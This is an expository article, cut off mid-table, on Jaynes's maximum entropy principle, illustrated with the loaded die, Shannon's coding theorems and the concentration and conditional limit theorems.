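# The maximum entropy principle and its link to minimax decisions

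## What the principle says

The maximum entropy principle is a rule for choosing probabilities when the available information does not settle them. A typical user knows one or more averages, such as the mean energy of a gas or the mean score of a die, and needs a probability for each outcome. Many sets of probabilities usually agree with the averages, and the rule is to choose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication. The physicist Edwin T. Jaynes proposed the rule in 1957. The philosopher Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, describes its rapid uptake in physics, engineering and statistics, and a conference series on such methods held its 42nd meeting in 2023. The rule is also linked to decision theory. For a forecaster with a logarithmic loss, the distribution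 the rule selects is the minimax decision, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

### Probabilities, averages and conditioning

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For one toss of a die, the outcomes are the six faces. The probability of a larger event, such as an even score, is the sum of the probabilities of the faces in it. Infinitely many distributions on the six faces obey these rules, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* points out, and only the one with 1/6 on every face describes a fair die.

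The expected value of a quantity is its average weighted by probability, found by multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the products. A fair die has an expected score of 3.5, even though no single toss can give that score.

New information often comes as an event, and the standard Bayesian rule for updating on an event is conditioning. Conditioning rules out the outcomes incompatible with the event and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. Someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number rules out 1, 3 and 5, and raises the probabilities of 2, 4 and 6 from 1/6 to 1/3 each. In general, the probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), provided P(A) is not zero.

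Conditioning needs a starting distribution and an event to condition on. The statement "the expected score is 4.5" provides neither. It describes the distribution itself, so it doesn't rule out any face of the die. A known fact that narrows the candidate distributions in this way is called a constraint. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, required such facts to be at least testable, meaning that for any proposed distribution, there must be a procedure that determines unambiguously whether the distribution agrees with the fact. "The mean is 4.5" is testable, but "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the mean might be high" is not.

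### The principle of insufficient reason

There was already an old rule for choosing a starting distribution. A reasoner who has no ground for favouring one of several alternatives gives them all the same probability. Jacob Bernoulli assumed in *Ars Conjectandi* (1713) that all cases "can happen with equal ease" unless something distinguishes them. A century later Pierre-Simon Laplace built this assumption into his definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. The rule became known as the principle of insufficient reason, and in 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes gave it its other common name, the principle of indifference.

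Laplace's version looks circular, because "equally possible" seems to mean "equally probable". Keynes tried to avoid this by wording the principle in terms of the absence of known reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) doubts that he fully succeeded, since judging the evidence to be evenly balanced between the cases may itself rest on probabilities. An older complaint, which also applies to maximum entropy, is that the answer depends on how one lists the cases.

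A different limitation led to Jaynes's proposal. The principle of insufficient reason works only where the reasoner has no information that distinguishes the cases. It can be extended slightly, as in Williamson's example of an experiment with four possible outcomes, the first of which has probability 0.1. The other three must share 0.9, and since nothing distinguishes them, each gets 0.3. But if the reasoner knows only that a die has an expected score of 4.5, high scores must on the whole be more probable than low ones, and there is no group of faces over which to spread the probability equally.

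### Entropy

What the reasoner needs is a way to compare distributions that are not equal, to judge which of them is closer to complete uncertainty. Shannon's entropy gives one. For a distribution p over a finite set of outcomes,

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over the outcomes and an outcome with probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity −log p(x) is small when x was nearly certain to happen and large when it was improbable, so one can think of it as the surprise at seeing x. Entropy is then the expected surprise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit.

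A die that always lands on 6 has entropy 0. A fair coin has entropy log 2 (0.693 nats), and a fair die has entropy log 6 (1.792 nats), the maximum for six outcomes. Entropy falls as probability concentrates on fewer outcomes. Other formulas also behave this way, but Shannon set a few conditions that a measure of uncertainty should meet and proved that only his formula meets them, up to a choice of unit.

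### Jaynes's proposal

Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton University library as a graduate student in statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat and matter from the statistics of their particles. According to the mathematician Holmes in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he told the story in lectures to the Mobil Oil Company in 1956 and ranked Shannon's paper above any scientific work since the Dirac equation. Most physicists thought less of it because it had brought them no new results. Shannon himself published a short piece that year asking for moderation in applying information theory to other fields.

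Jaynes's principle was that a reasoner with partial information must use the distribution that has the greatest entropy "subject to whatever is known". He argued that any other choice would amount to an "arbitrary assumption of information which by hypothesis we do not have". In the abstract of *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), he describes the estimate as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

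Jaynes also made a stronger claim in the abstract, that the method's results are the best estimates the available information allows "whether or not the results agree with experiment". He could say this because he treated the rule as a form of inference, and a sound inference from incomplete premises can have a false conclusion. If a real die with a mean score of 4.5 did not follow the maximum entropy distribution, Jaynes would have concluded that some unstated constraint was also at work. In 1968 he even called the principle most useful in exactly those cases where the observed distribution fails to match the predicted one. The drawback of this position is that no single experiment can count against the rule, and so none can count for it in any simple way. Support for the rule has to come from arguments that greatest entropy is the right standard, or from its record over many problems.

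### The loaded die

The standard example comes from lectures Jaynes gave at Brandeis University in 1962. In the version in the Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, someone tosses a die N times and reports only that the average score was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average about 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. The usual solution, also used here, takes 4.5 as the expected score on that toss. This goes beyond the report, since the average of a few past tosses is weak evidence about an expected value.

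The six probabilities must sum to 1 and give a mean of 4.5, and many distributions satisfy both conditions. One is half 4s and half 5s. Another is 70% 6s and 30% 1s, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5. The probability of a six can be anything from 0 to 0.7, and the probability of a one can be anything from 0 to 0.3. The table lists five of the possible distributions.

| Candidate | Probabilities of faces 1 to 6 | Entropy (nats) |
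|---|---|---|
| 70% 6s, 30% 1s | 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.7 | 0.611 |
| Half 4s, half 5s | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 |
| Equal chances of 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Probabilities rising in a straight line | 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310 | 1.595 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347 | 1.614 |

To find the last row, one maximises −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ i pᵢ = 4.5. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this into a problem without constraints, by adding each constraint to the objective with an unknown coefficient:

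L = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ i pᵢ − 4.5).

At the maximum the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero, which gives

−log pᵢ − 1 + α + λi = 0.

So log pᵢ is a constant plus λi, and pᵢ itself is proportional to xⁱ, where x = exp(λ). Each face is x times as probable as the face below it. The first constraint fixes the constant of proportionality, and the second fixes x. The mean is 4.5 when Σ (i − 4.5) xⁱ = 0, which simplifies to

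3x⁵ + x⁴ − x³ − 3x² − 5x − 7 = 0.

This equation has exactly one positive root, x ≈ 1.449. Dividing the six powers of x by their sum, about 26.66, gives the probabilities in the table. The entropy is 1.614 nats, compared with 1.792 for a fair die.

A point with zero derivatives is not always a maximum, but here it must be, because entropy is strictly concave. This means that a mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than the average of their entropies. An equal mixture of the first two rows of the table, for instance, has an entropy of 1.345, about double that of either row. Two different distributions with a mean of 4.5 therefore cannot tie for the greatest entropy, because their mixture would have the same mean and more entropy.

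Jaynes's reason counts against the first three candidates in the table, but not clearly against the straight-line distribution. The first three make claims that the evidence doesn't support. For example, half 4s and half 5s implies that the die never lands on 6, and a mean of 4.5 is no evidence for that, so calling such a choice an arbitrary assumption seems right. The straight-line distribution excludes no outcome, is as simple to describe as the maximum entropy distribution in the last row, and has only 0.019 nats less entropy. It also has the smallest sum of squared probabilities of all the candidates, which makes it the best under a different measure of spread. Someone who prefers it to the last row has not obviously added any information. Ruling it out requires an argument for Shannon's measure in particular, which the intuition about unwarranted assumptions does not provide.

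Some critics would not choose a single distribution at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this dispute as it arose over the principle of insufficient reason. Critics say the rule extracts information from ignorance. Its defenders answer that any unequal assignment would represent knowledge the reasoner lacks, and the critics reply that a reasoner without that knowledge should hold imprecise probabilities, or none. For the loaded die, imprecise probabilities would mean reporting only that the probability of a six lies between 0 and 0.7. Jaynes wanted a single distribution because he was thinking of decisions. He argued that once the loss function and the data are fixed, only the prior probabilities are left to guide a choice among the admissible options. He also thought that two people with the same information ought to assign the same probabilities, so he disagreed with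 the subjective Bayesians of his day, who allowed them to differ.

A definite distribution may still be a poor basis for prediction. Under the maximum entropy solution, the standard deviation of the next score is about 1.5, hardly less than the 1.7 of a fair die. Jaynes made clear that the method gives reliable predictions only for quantities whose maximum entropy distribution has a sharp peak, and that a single toss of a die is not such a quantity.

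### The general form

The same steps work for any finite set of outcomes and any number of averages. Suppose that the reasoner knows the expected values F₁, …, Fₘ of m functions f₁, …, fₘ of the outcome. The maximum entropy distribution, where all outcomes can have positive probability, is

p(x) = exp(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x)) / Z,

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of the numerator over all outcomes. Each multiplier λₖ takes whatever value makes the corresponding average come out right, which is the condition that the derivative of log Z with respect to λₖ equals Fₖ. With no constraints there are no multipliers, every outcome gets the same probability, and the principle reduces to insufficient reason. The die has one function, the score itself, with λ = log 1.449 ≈ 0.371. If the information were only that the expected score is at least 4.5, the answer would be the same, because entropy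 falls as the mean moves away from 3.5.

An example in Jaynes shows how much a constraint can change an estimate. An impurity atom can sit at any of n positions along a crystal, and X-ray measurements have shown that the average of cos(kx), where x is the position and k a constant, is 0.3. The maximum entropy distribution is then proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kx)). It gives an estimate of 0.48 for sin²(kx), which governs how the atom reflects neutrons. This is close to the 0.50 that equal probabilities would give. If the measured average had been 0.95, the estimate would have dropped to 0.09.

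Statisticians call distributions of this form exponential families, and they include many familiar distributions. The normal distribution, for example, has the greatest entropy of any distribution on the real line with a given mean and variance. If the outcomes are the microscopic states of a physical system and the only constraint is its expected energy, maximizing entropy gives the distribution that J. Willard Gibbs had made the basis of statistical mechanics, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Jaynes started with this case in 1957 because he wanted to show that the rules of statistical mechanics follow from inference, without any special physical argument.

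### Relative entropy and the reference measure

So far, all six faces have counted equally before the constraint is applied. Bernoulli had already seen that this choice can be wrong, and proposed that a case that happens three times as easily as the others should count as three cases. In the modern theory, this weighting of the outcomes is called the reference measure, and it is uniform in the simplest form of the principle.

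To handle other weightings one uses relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far a distribution p departs from a distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The relative entropy D(p‖q) is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, and D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ. When q is uniform over n outcomes, D(p‖q) = log n − H(p), so maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing relative entropy from the uniform distribution. The maximum entropy distribution for the loaded die has a relative entropy of 1.792 − 1.614 = 0.178 nats from the fair die, the smallest of any distribution with a mean of 4.5.

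The extended rule replaces the uniform distribution with any distribution q and selects, among the distributions that meet the constraints, the one with the smallest relative entropy from q. The solution keeps its exponential form, with q(x) as an extra factor, so p(x) is proportional to q(x) exp(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x)). Strict concavity again guarantees at most one solution. Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, traces both versions to Ludwig Boltzmann, who derived the formula for uniform weights in 1877 and the one for general weights in 1878.

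Suppose that the die has seven sides, with the number 6 on two of them, and that the expected score is again 4.5. The natural reference measure gives the scores 1 to 5 a weight of 1/7 each and the score 6 a weight of 2/7. The rule now gives

0.073, 0.090, 0.111, 0.137, 0.170, 0.420.

The probability of a six rises from 0.347 to 0.420, although the constraint is the same. The multiplier is smaller, about 0.212, because the extra side already raises the mean part of the way.

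For continuous quantities, we need a reference measure. If we replace the sum in the entropy formula with an integral, the value changes when we change the variable, for example from the length of a cube's side to its volume. Strimmer notes that relative entropy stays the same as long as we transform both distributions together.

One can understand q as a weighting that belongs to the description of the problem, as with the seven-sided die, or as a prior, the distribution that a reasoner held before learning the constraint. If q is a prior, the extended rule is a method for updating beliefs. Like conditioning, it takes an old distribution and a new piece of information and returns a new distribution.

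## Shannon's entropy as code length

The maximum entropy distribution for the loaded die is better than the straight-line distribution only if Shannon's formula is the right measure of uncertainty. Shannon's main argument for the formula came from engineering. When the frequency of each symbol from a source is known, entropy is the smallest average number of binary digits per symbol that a code for the source can use.

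### The problem of efficient coding

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Shannon considered the meaning of a message irrelevant to the engineering, but it mattered that each message comes from a set of possible messages. The designer of a telegraph line doesn't know which message a customer will send, so the line has to work for all of them.

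If n messages are equally likely, a natural measure of the information in one of them is log n. Shannon preferred the logarithm to n itself because it adds up as engineers expect. Two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, although the number of possible contents is squared. He measured information in bits, a word he credited to J. W. Tukey. A teletype machine with 32 symbols needs 5 bits per symbol, since 2⁵ = 32.

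Most sources produce some symbols more often than others, and a good code can save length by giving the common ones shorter codewords. Telegraph operators sent a single dot for E, the most common letter in English, and longer sequences for Q, X and Z. To find out how large such savings can be, Shannon modelled a source as a random process that produces symbols with known probabilities. In one of his simpler models of English, each letter is independent of the ones before it, and E has probability 0.12 and W has 0.02. His theory also covers sources in which the probabilities depend on earlier letters, but independent symbols are enough to show how entropy relates to code length.

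### Prefix codes and the Kraft inequality

A binary code gives each symbol a string of 0s and 1s, its codeword. For four symbols A, B, C and D, the obvious code is 00, 01, 10 and 11. If A is very common, it should have a shorter codeword, but some choices of codewords make messages ambiguous. With the codewords 0, 1, 00 and 11, a receiver who sees 00 can't tell whether the message was AA or C.

A prefix code avoids this problem because no codeword is the beginning of another. An example in Shannon's paper uses 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The string 0110100 can be split only as 0, 110, 10, 0, which is ACBA, and a reader knows that a codeword has ended as soon as its last digit arrives.

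Short codewords have a price, which the Kraft inequality makes exact. If k(x) is the length of the codeword for x, every prefix code satisfies

Σ 2^(−k(x)) ≤ 1.

To see why, let m be the length of the longest codeword and consider all 2^m strings of m digits. A codeword of length k is the beginning of 2^(m−k) of them. No string can begin with two different codewords, because the shorter codeword would then be the beginning of the longer one. So the numbers 2^(m−k(x)) add up to at most 2^m, and dividing by 2^m gives the inequality. In the example, four of the eight three-digit strings begin with 0, two with 10, one with 110 and one with 111. No string is left over, so no codeword can become shorter unless another becomes longer.

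Conversely, a prefix code exists for any lengths that satisfy the inequality. To construct it, one lists the symbols from the shortest codeword to the longest. For each symbol x, one adds up 2^(−k) over the symbols before it and writes the total in binary to k(x) places. The digits after the point are the codeword for x. In the example, the totals are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, or 0.0, 0.10, 0.110 and 0.111 in binary, so the codewords are 0, 10, 110 and 111. Shannon built codes in the same way from running totals of the probabilities.

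The numbers 2^(−k(x)) are positive and sum to at most 1. If they sum to less than 1, the code wastes room and at least one codeword could be shorter. If they sum to exactly 1, they form a probability distribution,

q(x) = 2^(−k(x)), or equivalently k(x) = −log₂ q(x).

Choosing such a code therefore amounts to choosing a distribution. Codewords of length 1, 2, 3 and 3 correspond to probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The surprise −log q(x) at seeing an outcome x is the length of its codeword, apart from the unit. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, rely on this match to treat finding a short code and forecasting under logarithmic loss as essentially the same problem.

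Code lengths can't always equal −log₂ q(x) exactly, because codewords have whole numbers of digits. For a fair die, the ideal length is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 digits per face. Rounding each −log₂ q(x) up to the next whole number still satisfies the Kraft inequality, so a code with these lengths exists, and it uses less than one extra digit per symbol.

### The cost of using the wrong code

Suppose that A, B, C and D really do have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 then has an average length of

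1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits,

against 2 bits for the code with two digits per symbol. The average equals the entropy of the source in bits, since each codeword has length −log₂ p(x).

If the four symbols are in fact equally likely, the same code costs (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits. The best code now uses two digits for everything and costs 2 bits, so the excess is 0.25 bits. This is the relative entropy D(p‖q) of the true distribution p, which is uniform, from the distribution q that matches the code:

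1/4 × [log₂(1/2) + log₂ 1 + log₂ 2 + log₂ 2] = 1/4 × (−1 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.25.

The same is true in general. If symbols follow p and the code matches q, the average length is

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The left-hand side is called the cross entropy, and *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (Balsubramani, 2024) defines the entropy of p as its smallest value over all q. No q gives a smaller value than q = p, because log t ≤ t − 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over p gives −D(p‖q) ≤ Σ q(x) − 1 in nats, and the right-hand side is at most zero by the Kraft inequality. So no prefix code for single symbols can have an average length below the entropy.

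The opposite mistake, using two digits per symbol when the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, also adds 0.25 bits per symbol, but the two amounts usually differ, as they do for the loaded die. Someone sure that the die lands only on 4 or 5, with equal chances, would use the codewords 0 and 1 and have none left for a 6. If the die is fair, the expected excess length is infinite. Someone who uses the ideal code for a fair die when only 4s and 5s occur, with equal chances, uses just 1.585 extra bits per toss.

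*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* uses "relative entropy" differently, to mean the ratio of a source's entropy to the maximum possible with the same symbols, which is 7/8 in this example.

### The source coding theorem

Rounding to whole digits can waste a lot when there are few symbols. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 has an entropy of 0.469 bits, but a code for single tosses needs at least one digit per toss. Encoding several tosses at once reduces the waste. For pairs, one can use 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. This code uses an average of 1.29 digits per pair, or 0.645 per toss. The best code for groups of three uses 0.533 per toss.

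Rounding up adds less than one digit per block, whatever the block's length. A block of N independent symbols has N times the entropy of one symbol, so the average code length per symbol lies between H and H + 1/N. Longer blocks therefore bring this average as close to H as desired, and the lower bound from the Kraft inequality applies to blocks too. This is the source coding theorem. Shannon stated it for a channel that carries C bits per second. A source with entropy H bits per symbol can use the channel at any average rate below C/H symbols per second, and no code can exceed C/H. He also noted that near-ideal coding usually requires a long delay while the transmitter collects a block.

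By the theorem, the entropy in bits of each candidate distribution for the loaded die is about the smallest number of binary digits per toss needed to store a long record of tosses. The maximum entropy die needs 2.33, a fair die needs 2.58, and a die that gives half 4s and half 5s needs 1. The difference between the first two, about 0.26, is the relative entropy of 0.178 nats converted to bits. Among all dice with a mean score of 4.5, the maximum entropy die has the record that is hardest to compress, but over 1,000 tosses it needs fewer than 30 digits more than the straight-line die.

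### Shannon's uniqueness theorem

Shannon had introduced entropy a few pages before the coding results, and in a different way. He asked for a function H(p₁, …, pₙ) that measures how uncertain we are of an outcome when we know its probabilities. It should be continuous, so that a tiny change in the probabilities does not make it jump. With n equally likely outcomes it should grow with n. And if someone splits a choice into two successive stages, the uncertainty of the whole should be the uncertainty of the first stage plus the average uncertainty of the second. For probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, one can first choose between the first outcome and the other two, and then, in the half of cases where it is needed, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The condition requires that

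H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + 1/2 × H(2/3, 1/3).

Shannon proved that the only functions with all three properties are −K Σ p log p, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. The proof starts with equally likely outcomes. Let A(s) be the uncertainty when there are s of them. A choice among sᵐ outcomes is the same as m successive choices among s, so the staging condition gives A(sᵐ) = m A(s). The only increasing functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. For any s and t and a large number n, there is an m for which tⁿ lies between sᵐ and sᵐ⁺¹. Taking logarithms, log t / log s lies between m/n and (m + 1)/n. Since A is increasing, A(t)/A(s) lies between the same two numbers. These numbers differ by 1/n, and n can be as large as we like, so the two ratios are equal, and A(s) = K log s.

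Unequal probabilities come from grouping equal ones. Put the faces of a fair die into groups of three, two and one, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Choosing a face is the same as choosing a group and then a face within it, so with K = 1,

log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + 1/2 log 3 + 1/3 log 2 + 1/6 log 1.

This gives H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = 1.7918 − 0.7804 = 1.0114 nats, the same as −Σ p log p. The method works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends the formula to irrational ones.

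This theorem gives some reason to prefer the maximum entropy distribution to the straight-line one. The straight-line distribution has the smallest sum of squared probabilities, so we would choose it if we measured uncertainty by 1 − Σ p². That measure is continuous and grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, but it fails the staging condition. For probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, it gives 0.611 directly and 0.722 by stages. The two agree if we multiply the second stage by 1/4, the square of its probability, instead of 1/2. The case against this measure therefore depends on weighting each stage by its probability rather than by the square. Shannon's reason for that weighting was that the second choice occurs only half the time. This is compelling for code lengths, because a digit sent half the time adds half a digit to the average length. It is less clear why uncertainty in general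 has to add up in the same way.

Shannon wrote that the theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that he gave it mainly to make his definitions plausible. He thought their real justification lay in their implications, such as the coding theorem.

### From measuring to maximising

Shannon started from given probabilities ("These probabilities are known", he wrote) and used entropy to measure the uncertainty that remains. Jaynes used entropy in the opposite direction, to find unknown probabilities. He was working on the idea by 1951. According to Rosenkrantz (1989), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics I (1957)*, Jaynes wrote a first version that year as a private communication to the physicist G. Uhlenbeck, hoping to win his support.

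The uniqueness theorem doesn't support Jaynes's use of the measure. It ranks distributions by how uncertain they are, and a reasoner could accept the ranking without choosing the distribution at the top. Take someone who knows only that the die has an expected score of 4.5 and decides to average all the distributions that fit, counting them equally. The average is

0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.261, 0.342,

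which also has a mean of 4.5, and its entropy is 1.611 nats, just below the maximum of 1.614. This reasoner can agree with Shannon about every measurement of uncertainty and still disagree with Jaynes about the die. Jaynes could object that equal weights on the candidate distributions are themselves an arbitrary assumption. He may be right, but Shannon's three conditions have no bearing on the question, since they concern the uncertainty of a given distribution. To settle it one needs a premise about how to infer, and later authors supplied such premises as axioms on the inference rule itself.

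Shannon sometimes maximised entropy, but not to infer unknown probabilities. To match a source to a channel, he looked for the input probabilities with the greatest entropy, because these use the channel to its full capacity. The engineer sets those probabilities by choosing the code, so they don't need to be inferred. Shannon also maximised entropy for engineers who decide not to use all they know. His example was a machine that computes the digits of π. Its entropy is zero, since a second machine at the other end could compute the same digits. If a second machine is impractical, the engineer can ignore what is known about the digits and build a system able to send any digits. Likewise, an engineer might use the letter frequencies of English and nothing else about the language. Shannon advised considering the source with the greatest entropy among those with these frequencies, because its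 entropy is the channel capacity the system needs.

Jaynes later based an argument for his principle on the same design problem, in *Introduction to Communication Theory* (1996), a draft chapter of his book on probability. He first argued that entropy in Shannon's theory measures the uncertainty of the engineer who designs the equipment. It can't measure the sender's uncertainty, because the sender knows the message, or the receiver's, because the capacity needed to carry a message doesn't depend on what the receiver knows.

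Jaynes considered an engineer who knows the frequencies of letters in past messages and nothing else. The maximum entropy distribution with these expected frequencies makes the letters independent, so the probability of a message is the product of the frequencies of its letters. The ideal code for this distribution uses −log₂ f binary digits for a letter with frequency f. The length of an encoded message therefore depends only on how often each letter occurs, not on the order of the letters. If Q is always followed by U and the engineer doesn't know it, the encoded messages are still no longer than the engineer planned for. Jaynes called this design "the safest one possible on his state of knowledge".

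The maximum entropy code is safe, but it can use many more digits than necessary. If a source produces the letters A and B equally often, this code uses one digit per letter. If the messages in fact always alternate, as in ABABAB, a code designed for alternation needs only one digit for a whole message of known length, to indicate which letter comes first. But that code can't send AAB at all. An engineer who only knows the frequencies has no evidence of alternation, and would take a large risk by using that code to get shorter messages that may not be possible.

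Jaynes complained that Shannon had not noticed this robustness, although Shannon's advice about the engineer who uses only letter frequencies comes close to it. Unlike the uniqueness theorem, the argument gives a reason to maximise entropy when the source is unknown. Grünwald and Dawid describe the usual rationales for the maximum entropy principle as often "unclear or disputed", and they offer a similar argument based on worst-case loss.

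The engineer's guarantee about code length holds only if the letter frequencies stay the same, and Jaynes doubted that English has a single true set of them. Linotype machines, which set type for newspapers, had keys in the order ETAOIN SHRDLU, supposedly from the most common letter to the least, but a count published in 1942 gave ETANOR ISHDLF. The last volume of an encyclopedia has more Zs than the first. A code designed for the first volume gives Z a long codeword, so the extra Zs make the encoded text of the last volume longer.

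## Arguments from counting sequences

In the great majority of long sequences of die tosses that average 4.5, the six faces appear in nearly the proportions of the maximum entropy distribution. Counting sequences in this way requires no measure of uncertainty, because entropy enters as an approximation to the logarithm of the number of sequences with given proportions.

### Sequences and histograms

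*Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) describes five tosses of a die at three levels of detail. The full record is an ordered sequence, such as 4, 2, 6, 2, 5, and there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sequences. A histogram records only how many times each face came up, and there are 252 possible histograms. The average is less detailed still, with only 26 possible values.

The number of sequences that share a histogram is the multinomial coefficient

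W = N! / (n₁! n₂! … n₆!),

where N is the number of tosses and nᵢ the number of times that face i came up. There are N! ways to order N tosses, and dividing by each nᵢ! removes the reorderings that merely swap tosses with the same score.

Ten tosses of a die with an average of 4.5 add up to 45, and 831,204 of the 60,466,176 possible sequences have this total. Only 252 of them contain five 4s and five 5s, and 120 contain seven 6s and three 1s. One 1, one 3, two 4s, three 5s and three 6s also add up to 45 and can appear in 50,400 different orders, the most for any histogram with this total.

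For long records, Stirling's formula, log n! ≈ n log n − n, simplifies the count. Writing pᵢ for the proportion nᵢ/N,

log W ≈ N log N − Σ nᵢ log nᵢ = −N Σ pᵢ log pᵢ = N H(p).

The number of sequences therefore grows roughly as exp(N H), so a small difference in entropy per toss becomes a very large difference in the count. Of the sequences of 1,000 tosses, about 3 × 10²⁹⁹ are half 4s and half 5s. The histogram closest to the maximum entropy distribution, in which faces 1 to 6 appear 54, 79, 114, 166, 240 and 347 times, has about 7 × 10⁶⁹³ sequences, more than 10³⁹⁴ times as many. It also has about 50 million times as many as the straight-line distribution, although the two are close in entropy.

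This short form of Stirling's formula overstates the larger count by a factor of about 8 million. Balsubramani gives the next term, ½ log(2πN) − ½ Σ log(2πnᵢ), which removes nearly all of the error. The term is almost the same for the straight-line histogram, so it hardly affects the comparison.

### The Wallis derivation

In 1962 Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes a way of using this count to assign probabilities to a single toss. Jaynes (1995) presents it in *Probability Theory* as an alternative to the argument from Shannon's uniqueness theorem. In Wallis's version, the reasoner scatters units of probability instead of tossing a die.

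Suppose the reasoner divides the total probability into 1,000 units of 0.001 each. A blindfolded helper throws the units into six equal boxes, one for each face, so that every unit is equally likely to land in any box. The number of units in a box, divided by 1,000, becomes the proposed probability of that face. If the proposed distribution doesn't have a mean of 4.5, the reasoner discards it and the helper throws all the units again. The reasoner adopts the first distribution that passes.

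Only about one throw in 3 × 10⁷⁹ would pass, so the reasoner should work out the most probable result instead. A particular histogram has probability W/6ᴺ, where N is now the number of units. Since 6ᴺ is the same for every histogram, the most probable one that passes is the one with the greatest W. With 10 units, three histograms tie for the greatest W, but the ties and the coarse steps of 0.1 arise only because the units are so large. As the units become smaller, (1/N) log W approaches H(p), and the most probable result approaches the maximum entropy distribution.

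Gatterbauer's lecture slides (*cs7840 P3 L15 Maximum Entropy*, 2025) recommend this derivation because it needs only combinatorics and limits, and no notion of "uncertainty". It still needs a reference measure, which is the size of the boxes. If each unit lands in the box for face i with probability qᵢ, the probability of a histogram is W ∏ᵢ qᵢ^(nᵢ). Its logarithm, divided by N, approaches −D(p‖q) as N grows, so the most probable result is the distribution with the smallest relative entropy from q. For the seven-sided die with two 6s, the box for 6 would be twice as large as the others.

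### The concentration theorem

That a distribution is the single most probable one is only a weak reason to choose it. Among the sequences of 1,000 die tosses that average 4.5, only about one in 68,000 has the histogram closest to the maximum entropy distribution. The argument is much stronger if nearly all the other sequences have similar histograms, and *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (Jaynes 1989, written in 1979) gives a theorem on how similar they are.

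The theorem concerns the entropy shortfall, the amount by which the entropy of a sequence's histogram falls below the maximum. For large N, 2N times the shortfall approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squares of independent standard normal variables. The number of squares is called the degrees of freedom. For the die it is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, since the six proportions must add up to 1 and give the right mean.

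To see where the squares come from, let p* be the maximum entropy distribution and f the proportions in a sequence with the same mean. Because log p* is a constant plus a multiple of the score, its average is the same under f as under p*. The shortfall H(p*) − H(f) is therefore exactly D(f‖p*), which is about ½ Σ (fᵢ − pᵢ*)²/pᵢ* when f is close to p*. The number of sequences falls off exponentially with N times this sum, giving a bell curve in the four directions f can vary in.

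A chi-squared variable with 4 degrees of freedom is below 9.49 with probability 95%. Dividing 9.49 by 2N = 2,000 gives 0.0047, so about 95% of the sequences of 1,000 tosses that average 4.5 have an entropy between 1.6089 and the maximum of 1.6136. About 95% of these sequences contain between 327 and 368 sixes, and the maximum entropy distribution predicts 347.

Half 4s and half 5s has a shortfall of 0.92, almost 200 times the 95% limit. The straight-line distribution has a shortfall about four times the limit, and about two sequences in ten million have an entropy that low. This is a clearer case against it than the uniqueness theorem, but it depends on the number of tosses, N, because the limit is proportional to 1/N. With fewer than about 260 tosses, the straight-line distribution would fall within the limit.

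### The distribution of a single toss

In 1981, Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover proved the conditional limit theorem, a result related to the concentration theorem that describes a single draw rather than the proportions in a whole record. Suppose N independent draws come from a distribution q, and we learn the average of some quantity over them. As N grows, the distribution of the first draw given this average approaches the distribution with the smallest relative entropy from q among those with the same average. If q is uniform, this is the maximum entropy distribution with that average.

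For short runs of a fair die one can work out the probabilities exactly, and they approach the limit quickly.

| Tosses, averaging 4.5 | Probabilities of faces 1 to 6 on the first toss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.038, 0.075, 0.125, 0.188, 0.263, 0.313 |
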